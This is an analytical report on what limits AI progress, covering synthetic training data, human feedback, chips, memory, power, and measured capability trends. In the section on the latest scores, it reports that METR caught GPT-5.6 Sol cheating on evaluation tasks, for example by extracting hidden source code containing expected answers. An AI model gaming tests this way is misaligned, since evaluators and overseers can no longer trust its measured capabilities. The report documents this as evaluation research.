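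*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a rougher check based on nanochat, an open project by Andrej Karpathy. Training nanochat to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. This split is only a guess that happens to fit the total, but it too makes data the largest factor.

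### Does scale explain the progress instead?

The comparison between the transformer and the older LSTM, described earlier, comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and extrapolating it to the scale of 2023 gave a much larger total:

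352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

Here 352 is the gain from switching to the transformer, 3.7 is the gain from adopting the Chinchilla ratio, and 2.6 is the gain from all the other changes counted. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Developers had to discover each of these two only once, and the gains from both grew as training runs got larger.

The total depends heavily on the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930 in an earlier abstract, about twice the current figure of 3,360. Even the higher figure leaves part of the estimated 22,000-fold gain unexplained, and better data is one possible explanation for the rest.

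This is compatible with the finding that progress comes mostly from data, because the two experiments measured different things. Patel's experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it misses the gain from replacing the LSTM. It also includes several model sizes at each budget, which gives even the 2019 recipe a good balance between model size and training text and removes most of the gain from Chinchilla scaling. The many smaller improvements that remain add up to a modest gain in both experiments.

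They do disagree about data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it and took a highly uncertain figure, by their own description, of at most 3-fold from earlier research. They acknowledge that newer collections such as UltraFineWeb could matter more, and cite Patel's experiment. Nobody has tested whether the 12-fold gain grows or shrinks in larger training runs, so data's contribution to frontier models remains unknown.

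The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If progress comes from a few changes that help more at larger scale, it slows down when compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep training one fixed design, a sparse transformer, on ever more compute. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but shows no progress against an ordinary transformer, where its advantage stays at a constant factor of 2. If progress comes from data, it can continue on a fixed amount of compute for as long as developers can find or make better text. Epoch AI considers data the more likely explanation for the previous year's gains, because training compute grew little over that time.

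### How developers make text

Most synthetic pretraining text starts from human text. For example, a model might rewrite a rambling forum thread about why bread fails to rise as a short lesson, a dialogue, or a question with an answer. The facts come from the thread, so the rewriting model doesn't need more knowledge than the model trained on its output. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens made by rewriting web pages, code and scientific text.

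Where a program can check the result, a model can also write training text from scratch. It might write 20 solutions to a maths problem, and the developer keeps those with the right answer. Even if only one is correct, the next model can learn from it, so the training text can be better than the first model's average output. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data.

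Successful rollouts from training environments can become text in the same way. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team adds records of agents at work to midtraining, starting when the model's context window is first extended beyond the 8,000 tokens used in pretraining. The model therefore sees many examples of tasks done successfully before RL training begins.

Generating text with a model costs much less than paying people to write it. The Decoder lists DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens. At that price, 10 trillion tokens would cost $2.8 million, plus the cost of processing the source pages. The same amount of text from Claude Opus 4.7, at $25 per million, would cost $250 million. Developers can therefore afford to have a cheap model rewrite a large part of the web and use the best models for a much smaller amount of text.

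### When synthetic text helps

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a systematic test of rewriting. The researchers trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens and varied the share of synthetic text from 10 to 90%. Every mixture did better than web text alone. The average score rose from 13.8 to a peak of 16.8 when synthetic text made up 60 to 80%. The main findings held for models of up to 6.2 billion weights. Rewritten text was stronger on logic, but models still needed the original pages for common sense and variety of language.

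Rewriting can also help when human text is scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) introduces SynPro, a method that adapts generated text to the model being trained. The researchers gave models with 400 million to 2 billion weights only a tenth of the human text that the Chinchilla ratio recommends. SynPro's text helped the models learn more from this small supply and kept the variety of the original. The researchers conclude that developers have underused human text rather than exhausted it.

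Rewriting a page can help a model learn even though it adds no new facts. A model normally needs many examples to learn a fact, and if it sees the same page ten times it may memorise the wording. Ten different versions repeat the fact while changing the text around it. They can also state a consequence that the original left out, if the writer gets it right.

*It's All Training* (2026) takes the idea furthest, with small models trained only on synthetic text. They had the best factual accuracy in their size classes, despite training on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than competing models. However, their range of knowledge was narrower. When asked about people and things its source documents did not cover, one model declined to answer in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. Refusing is better than inventing an answer, but a frontier developer also wants a model that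 can answer questions about obscure facts.

### When synthetic text makes a model worse

The best-known danger is model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on text written by the previous one and produces less varied text. Suppose one document in a million mentions a rare disease. If a model writes a million new documents and mentions the disease at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. A successor trained only on those documents would have no information about the disease, and neither would any later generation. Models also tend to overproduce common phrasings, which speeds up the loss.

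Keeping human text in the mixture largely prevents this, because each generation then trains on the rare documents again. Rewriting real pages helps for the same reason. *SPADE*, the self-designed training method described earlier, also lost most of its variety without source documents.

Careless AI text on the public web is a different problem because nobody has checked it or chosen it for a purpose. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data. As such pages multiply, the web could keep growing while becoming less useful for training.

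A model can also pass on its mistakes to models trained on its output. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one, often using much less compute. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But the company with the strongest model has no better model to learn from, so its synthetic text can raise quality mainly when the model has more time to think, has its answers checked or draws on human sources. The gains are therefore largest in maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and less certain in history or management.

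### Preference labels

After pretraining, developers need much less text, but it has to express a judgement about what is good. In the method that produced ChatGPT, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second network, a reward model, to predict their choices:

probability that A beats B = σ(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. RL then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The reward model can score millions of answers after learning from some tens of thousands of human choices.

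People often disagree about which answer is better. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, in 2022, pairs of annotators agreed roughly 73% of the time. If each annotator independently picks the majority's favourite with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which gives q ≈ 0.84, so about one label in six would go against the majority. A vote of three annotators would pick the majority's favourite 93% of the time, but it triples the cost. Voting can't help much when people disagree because they want different things, as when some prefer a short answer and others a thorough one.

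AI feedback has taken over much of this work. Anthropic showed in 2022 that a model could judge which of two answers was less harmful by following a list of written principles. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google took a model that had learned to summarise only from example summaries and trained it further on either AI or human labels. People preferred the further-trained model's summaries to the original's 71% of the time with AI labels and 73% of the time with human labels. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones.

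Some preferences can be identified without a judge. The K2 Team found that its small models tended to get stuck repeating themselves after training on long tasks. It collected examples of the loops and trained the models to prefer other continuations. A program can recognise a loop, so nobody had to compare the answers by hand. People are still needed to decide the principles and to check whether the AI judge applies them as intended.

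### Demonstrations and rubrics

A demonstration is an example of the work itself, such as a well-written legal memo. According to Vedder, the critical bottleneck in 2023 and 2024 was hiring people to write demonstrations and checking what they wrote. Training a model to imitate demonstrations rewards guessing, and more examples don't fix this. If the model doesn't know a fact that the expert knew, a confident guess will resemble the expert's answer more closely than an admission of ignorance would.

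Developers can now get many demonstrations from the models themselves by keeping their successful rollouts. This works only where the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognise the success. If the model never succeeds at a task, the developer still needs either human demonstrations or easier tasks that lead up to it.

Rubrics use experts' time more efficiently than demonstrations or direct grading, because a model can apply the rubric to every attempt at a task. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and takes 10 hours to write a task and its rubric. If the model being trained attempts the task 320 times, as Mechanize assumed, the expert's work costs about $3 per attempt, plus some extra compute for grading. Having the expert spend 15 minutes grading each attempt would cost $25 per attempt, and training would have to wait for the grades.

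This has made each piece of human work much more expensive, though models also get more training from it. An ordinary preference label cost less than a dollar in Lee and colleagues' comparison, while a task for an agent now usually costs $200 to $2,000. Total spending has grown too. Epoch AI notes that the labelling company Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data of all kinds. Both still spend far more on compute. Villalobos and colleagues predicted that companies would spend more on data than on compute if data became the bottleneck, but low spending on data could also mean that a company can't find enough good experts.

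The quality of a rubric is limited by how well the expert can explain what makes work good. An experienced editor may see at once that an article is dull but be unable to list the reasons, and a model trained on an incomplete list will learn to satisfy the list. Experts also disagree about conditions that sound precise, such as whether a contract clause is "reasonable". The developer then has to choose whose judgement to follow. An AI grader can apply that judgement consistently, but this isn't evidence that the judgement is right.

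## Compute, power and how long each shortage takes to relieve

A developer that uses models to write training text and apply rubrics saves experts' time but needs more chips. It also needs chips for training runs, experiments and serving customers, and chips assigned to one use are unavailable for the others.

### What developers use compute for

The best public evidence on how a developer divides its compute concerns OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Barber and Denain cited a projection of $19 billion for research and development, which would be 38% of that total. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a developer's compute serves users, which would leave a larger share, 50 to 70%, for research. The $19 billion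 projection dates from January at the latest, so OpenAI may have raised its research budget since.

Most research compute goes to experiments. If experiments still took 90% of OpenAI's research compute, as in the 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the final training runs for released models would take 4 to 7% of the company's total compute.

RL's share of those final runs has grown quickly. DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2, which includes RL, used more than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed RL using about as much as pretraining. These two cases put RL at roughly 10 to 50% of a final run, or about 0.4 to 3.5% of the company's total compute. RL's true share of total compute must be higher because many experiments are also RL runs, but the leading developers don't publish figures that separate them.

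Coding agents for researchers are a newer use of compute that doesn't fit these categories well, because they run on research compute but do the work of research staff. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month.

### How one shortage can look like another

Suppose a surge of customers takes three quarters of an RL team's chips, and the team cuts its attempts per task from 64 to 16. For tasks with a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success falls from 73% to 28%. Most of these tasks now teach the model nothing, and the team may conclude that it needs easier tasks when it actually needs more chips. A team can also mistake broken tasks for a shortage of chips. If half of a batch of tasks have broken graders, training takes twice as much compute for the same number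 of useful attempts.

A chip shortage can also look like a limit on context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Prompts 16 times as long therefore cut output 40-fold, so a provider short of chips has a strong reason to keep contexts short, even if its model handles long ones well.

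Much of this loss comes from rereading each user's stored keys and values from memory for every new token. Faster arithmetic doesn't help while the chips are waiting for that data.

### Chips and memory

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit. Perhaps 16 million H100s' worth were running, since chips take weeks or months to install. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further recently, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

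Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

Demand is probably growing faster still. Token counts at Google and across all providers have each grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected capacity for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold. Those counts cover models of every size, so demand for the strongest ones may have grown more slowly. Chip rental prices, which are harder to misread, rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, although they normally fall as chips age. If demand for the same models at the same price had outgrown supply threefold, rental prices would probably have risen much more, so cheaper models and more efficient software must have met part of the demand.

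High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, has limited chip production more than the processors have. Epoch AI found that HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, were the bottlenecks in 2025. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) still treated HBM as the limit in October and used projected HBM shipments to calculate how many chips the industry could make through 2027.

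The shortage has spread to ordinary memory, which the same manufacturers make. The software blogger Alderson recorded the price of one standard memory product rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026 that the market researcher IDC estimates that AI takes about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 as a result.

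More memory requires new factories. Alderson expects large amounts of new capacity in 2028, and the investor Tunguz quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as seeing "no relief until 2028". Both opinions come from outside the memory business, but they fit the time it usually takes to build and equip a factory. Processor capacity is growing too. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026.

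By outbidding other users, one company can get chips much sooner than the industry can make them. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic reportedly doubled its quarterly compute spending from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion.

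The leading developers can keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for a while because they don't yet use most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow little faster than total supply. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry's spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

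### Data centres and electricity

Chips are useless without a building that can power and cool them. According to Tunguz, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. A memory shortage also limited chip production that year, so chips were scarce worldwide even though Microsoft, one of the largest buyers, lacked places to install them.

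A developer with a site and a power supply can build quickly. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and finds that the size of the largest AI data centre doubles about every seven months. Money is a bigger obstacle at that scale. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion. Roughly two thirds of that pays for computing equipment, and the rest for land, buildings and power infrastructure.

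Forecasts of how much the industry will build differ widely. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, at an average cost of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger investment, relative to the economy, than the railways or electrification. The property firm JLL expects far less. It forecasts that global capacity, including data centres that don't run AI, will rise from 103 gigawatts to 200 by 2030 (EconoTimes, *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*, 2026).

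The International Energy Agency's projection is much closer to JLL's. Asianet Newsable reported in November that the agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. That is an average draw of 114 gigawatts, equal to 200 gigawatts of capacity running at 57%. The agency says delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment all limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency expects some will never be built.

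If the agency's projection is roughly right, electricity will slow the growth of AI compute before 2030. The agency attributes about three quarters of the projected increase, or some 390 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, the chips running at the end of 2025 would use at most about 160 terawatt-hours a year. By this rough calculation, AI's electricity use would grow about 3.5-fold in five years, or 28% a year. OpenAI gets about a third more computing from each unit of power every year. If the industry did the same, the world's AI compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, well below its recent pace of roughly threefold. The projection describes one policy scenario, however, and companies that build their own generators could exceed it.

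### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI forecast these limits in detail in August 2024, one month before the first versions of o1 appeared. It asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and examined four possible obstacles: power, chip production, text, and the time data takes to pass through a very large model. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible, with power as the tightest limit and chip production next.

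Its account of the physical obstacles has held up well. It predicted that packaging and HBM would limit chip production more than the supply of processors would, as happened in 2025. It also predicted single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, so the low end of that range is likely to be reached years early.

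The forecast was less useful for predicting how developers would use the compute. It left out training environments, because RL on long tasks had hardly begun, and it measured progress by the size of the largest training run. OpenAI's total compute did grow about fourfold a year, but Epoch AI believes that training compute for frontier models has grown little over the past year, while the models improved quickly. Developers put much of their compute into experiments, RL and serving users.

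### Compute for experiments

Researchers can run short of compute for experiments even when their company has plenty for its next model. Doubling a team's chips lets it run twice as many experiments at once, but doesn't double its progress, because it still has to wait for one round of results before designing the next. Researchers who choose better experiments need fewer rounds.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. The tested model described each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported the results, so the tested model's coding skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time over at most 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but they published a similar one. In it, the researcher must pick 500 million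 tokens from 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text as well as possible.

They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

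Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it would typically match the best expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human, including pay. The multiplier of the best model available at the time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results still doubles about every 14.6 months. Recent models have mostly improved by reaching a good human result sooner, and have made slower progress in surpassing it.

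If the same advantage held in a developer's own research, it would be worth as much as 2.3 times the compute for experiments, or about 11 months of growth in chip sales. The resulting speedup depends on compute's share in research. It would be 1.5-fold with a share of 0.45 and 1.7-fold with 0.67, the two shares discussed earlier. However, this gain is relative to unaided experts, and researchers at the leading companies already use AI, so they already have some of it.

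The gain would also leave several shortages in place. Better choices reduce the number of experiments, but an idea that researchers can only test near frontier size takes as much compute per test as before. Running fewer experiments frees chips for serving users only if the company decides to move them.

TasteVal's tasks are also easier to learn from than frontier research, because every experiment gets a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. The models were also clearly worse than the best people at accounting for random variation. The best people began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable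 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The benchmark doesn't test the ability to choose problems worth working on, and it doesn't show that models can invent methods. None of 540 final submissions by models contained a component that was new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used Cunningham and colleagues' model to examine whether better experiments could make AI progress sustain itself. They found that progress could sustain itself if AI ran the whole laboratory, but not if a third of research spending still went to people and experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. OpenAI seems to exceed that 30% today, since compute takes up most of its research budget and experiments take up most of that compute.

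### How long each shortage lasts

The table shows how long it takes to expand each input substantially once a company or the industry invests in it. A shortage can last longer if demand keeps growing.

| Shortage | Time to relieve | Main evidence | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and graders for ordinary software | Weeks to months | Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks for under $1,000 | Cost measured, time judged |
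| Tasks in a new expert field | Months to a year | Suppliers need new experts for each field | Judged |
| Accurate use of long context | About a year | Scores near 1 million tokens rose from under 20% to 96% | Measured, on one kind of test |
| Chips for one developer | Months | Anthropic doubled its spending in a quarter | Press reports of one case |
| Efficient use of experimental compute | 3 months per doubling | Jaffe and Sherburn | Measured on eight small tasks; judged for frontier research |
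| New chips worldwide | 9 months per doubling | Juniewicz and You | Measured |
| Data centres | 1 to 3 years | Colossus 1 doubled in six months, but many sites wait for power | Judged |
| Memory | 1 to 3 years | Tan and Alderson expect relief in 2028 | Judged |
| Chip factories | 3 to 5 years | Usual time to build and equip one | Judged |
| Grid connections and power plants | 3 to 10 years | The International Energy Agency reports long delays | Judged |
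| New learning methods | Unknown | Seven years separate the transformer from o1 | Judged |

Over the next few months, tasks and graders are the most likely bottleneck for any one skill, especially where experts disagree about what counts as good work. A developer that wants to improve its model's tax advice can rent chips sooner than it can find tax lawyers, agree on a rubric with them and remove exploits from the grader. This bottleneck moves from field to field and rarely slows all fields at once.

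Compute will probably limit the leading developers as a group more than anything else until about 2028. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips the industry can make, and some of those chips can't be used until the buildings for them are finished. Developers can ease the shortage by running better experiments, using smaller models and taking chips from other users, all of which work faster than building factories.

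If new memory factories open on time in 2028, electricity will probably become the tighter limit, because companies can't speed up a grid connection much by paying more. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic would by then hold about 40% of the world's AI compute and be running out of other users to outbid. Both dates could shift by a year or more in either direction.

A new learning method, if models turn out to need one, could come next month or not for a decade.

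## How the bottleneck has moved since 2019, beside the measured trend

Predicting how long a shortage will last is partly guesswork, but AI developers have already overcome several shortages that people expected to slow them down. Comparing the dates of those shortages with the ECI and the time horizon can show whether models improved faster or slower as each one eased.

### From compute to feedback from real work

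In 2019, developers had far more text than they could use. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, a tiny part of the web. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' errors fell predictably as developers added compute, and advised using most of the added compute for larger models. Developers relieved the resulting shortage of compute by buying more. According to Globaia, a data-visualisation site, frontier training compute has grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020.

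Text became scarce partly because researchers changed their minds about how much a model needs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on fewer than two tokens per weight. In 2022, DeepMind recommended 20, which meant training on about 3.4 times as much text than GPT-3 had used for the same compute. Later that year, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Developers avoided the shortage by using substitutes, mainly better-filtered web pages and repeated text.

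By late 2024, the worry about text had grown into doubt about pretraining. Sutskever spoke of "peak data" that December, and benchmark scores gave the sceptics some support. In Epoch AI's data, the best model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points above GPT-4, which was almost a year old. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest pretrained model up to then, but it scored five points below o1, released ten weeks earlier.

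OpenAI got around the shortage of text by training o1 with RL, which needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs extra human text. Text remained as scarce as before but limited progress less.

Developers then ran short of environments and tasks for models to practise on. In June 2025, Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) argued that computer use would improve slowly, because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could score the result, and because nobody had a large collection of recorded computer use for pretraining. He quoted Mechanize, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. By January 2026, the people Barber and Denain interviewed described environments and tasks as a key bottleneck. Developers eased it first by paying dozens of start-ups to supply more environments, and then by having models write them in place of people.

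Patel's essay also identified the shortage that gets the most attention in 2026, feedback from real work. He wrote that he still hired people for simple editing jobs because a model could not learn his preferences over time. Developers have only partly relieved this shortage. Cursor trains on its users' choices, and agents keep notes instead of learning. In 2025, Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* suggested the second approach, arguing that a chatbot that remembers past conversations gets much of the benefit without changing its weights.

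However, feedback from real work may not be what holds the leading developers back. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Globaia, the team saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. The team changed its mind about this several times during the work and warned that it might be missing some bottlenecks.

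### When the ECI sped up

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a new record on release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. The second line starts in September 2024, already 4.7 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the first line's rate.

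Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this break was real. For the ECI, METR's time horizon, a set of maths benchmarks and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They then added another model and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on the first three measures, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted it best. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't prove that progress changed suddenly.

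WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that developers have not focused on in RL. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of maths and programming, where RL works best. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in work that a program cannot check.

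The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected lines to data from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, five months before o1. The 90% interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024, which also ends before o1. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

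The method could explain part of this mismatch. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, a fit made of two lines that have to meet can only account for it by placing the bend too early. The 14-point line, extended backwards, crosses the 6-point line in early February 2024, which shows the size of the effect.

But the scores of non-reasoning models suggest that progress had already sped up before o1. Their record barely moved in the year after GPT-4. It then rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, and a line through the nine record-setting models of that year also rises by about 11 points a year. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a flat year with a much faster one. Measured from Claude 3 Opus, reasoning models raised the pace from 11 points a year to 14, rather than from 6 to 14.

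The old pace looks fastest if the trend line starts at the end of a flat period, and slow if it starts at GPT-4. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large advance that took competitors a year to match, and its score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Still, the best non-reasoning models seem to have improved quickly in 2024, when fears about running out of text were greatest.

### What the time horizon adds

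METR's time-horizon data go back to 2019, but the growth rate depends on the starting date and the set of tasks. The table shows METR's doubling-time estimates, with 95% intervals where METR gives them, and the annual growth each implies.

| Models included | First task set | January 2026 task set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223), or 3.6-fold a year | 196 days, or 3.6-fold |
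| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211), or 4.6-fold | 131 days (107 to 161), or 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days, or 10-fold | 89 days, or 17-fold |

The two estimates for 2019 to 2025 agree partly because they share data. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused their old results.

The doubling times of 196 and 131 days differ in both starting date and task set. With the first task set, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 165 when the data start in 2023. Switching to the new tasks lowers it further to 131, though the intervals for 165 and 131 overlap. A steady exponential would have the same doubling time whatever the starting date, so the falling figures within each column suggest acceleration. The evidence is weaker for the period since 2024, because that estimate covers fewer models and has no published interval.

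Some of that acceleration could come from the time-horizon scale itself. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and o1's was 40 minutes, according to Understanding AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks across most of that range are about equally hard for AI, so a modest improvement could look like very fast progress.

Analysts also disagree about when growth in the time horizon sped up. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024, one month after o1. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a fit that puts it in February or March 2024, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. The two fits use much the same data but lead to opposite conclusions about whether reasoning models came before the acceleration.

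The ECI and the time horizon agree on the recent pace. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the ECI's rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. This is a limited check, because both measures rely heavily on software tasks and Epoch AI derived the conversion from models that appear in both.

### The latest scores

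By spring 2026, the best models had become too good for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called the expanded task set nearly saturated. Globaia puts the best model's time horizon at about 17 hours as of April, slightly above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little the old task set can tell about newer models. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

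| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. A forecaster could use them to argue that progress had stalled since Claude Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, or that it had accelerated sharply. METR's November revision, which has longer tasks, should measure the best models more accurately. But a growth rate that spans both versions is sound only if the same older models have been tested on both sets of tasks.

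The ECI has no such ceiling yet. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, very close to the 162.0 predicted by the reasoning-model line. Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Epoch AI's line would have predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of that range.

The two sets of scores are on slightly different scales, though. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and GPT-4's score fell from 126 in the September data to 122 in the version that Globaia shows. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, so the gap between the two models grew from 24 points to 28 although neither model changed. A growth rate calculated from GPT-4's old score and Fable 5.2's new one would therefore be wrong.

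### Did progress slow down at each shortage?

The trend shows no visible change when the bottleneck moved from compute to text in 2022, but the data could hardly have shown one. METR's data include only three models from before 2023. Epoch AI's extended index puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022, with an interval from 104 to 122, which is too wide to tell whether progress over the following year was fast or slow.

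The flat year after GPT-4 is the best candidate for a real slowdown. A shortage of text could have caused it, or competitors may have needed time to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI's own best score rose by only 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes the catching-up explanation less convincing. But GPT-4o was also built to be fast and cheap, so it may not have been the most capable model OpenAI could have trained.

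The shortage of environments did not slow the ECI's growth. The record score rose at 12.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. It then rose at 18.2 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, even though developers were complaining about environments for much of that time. The acceleration is uncertain, because the second rate could be as low as 10 or as high as 25 points a year if the scores of GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5 are at opposite ends of their intervals.

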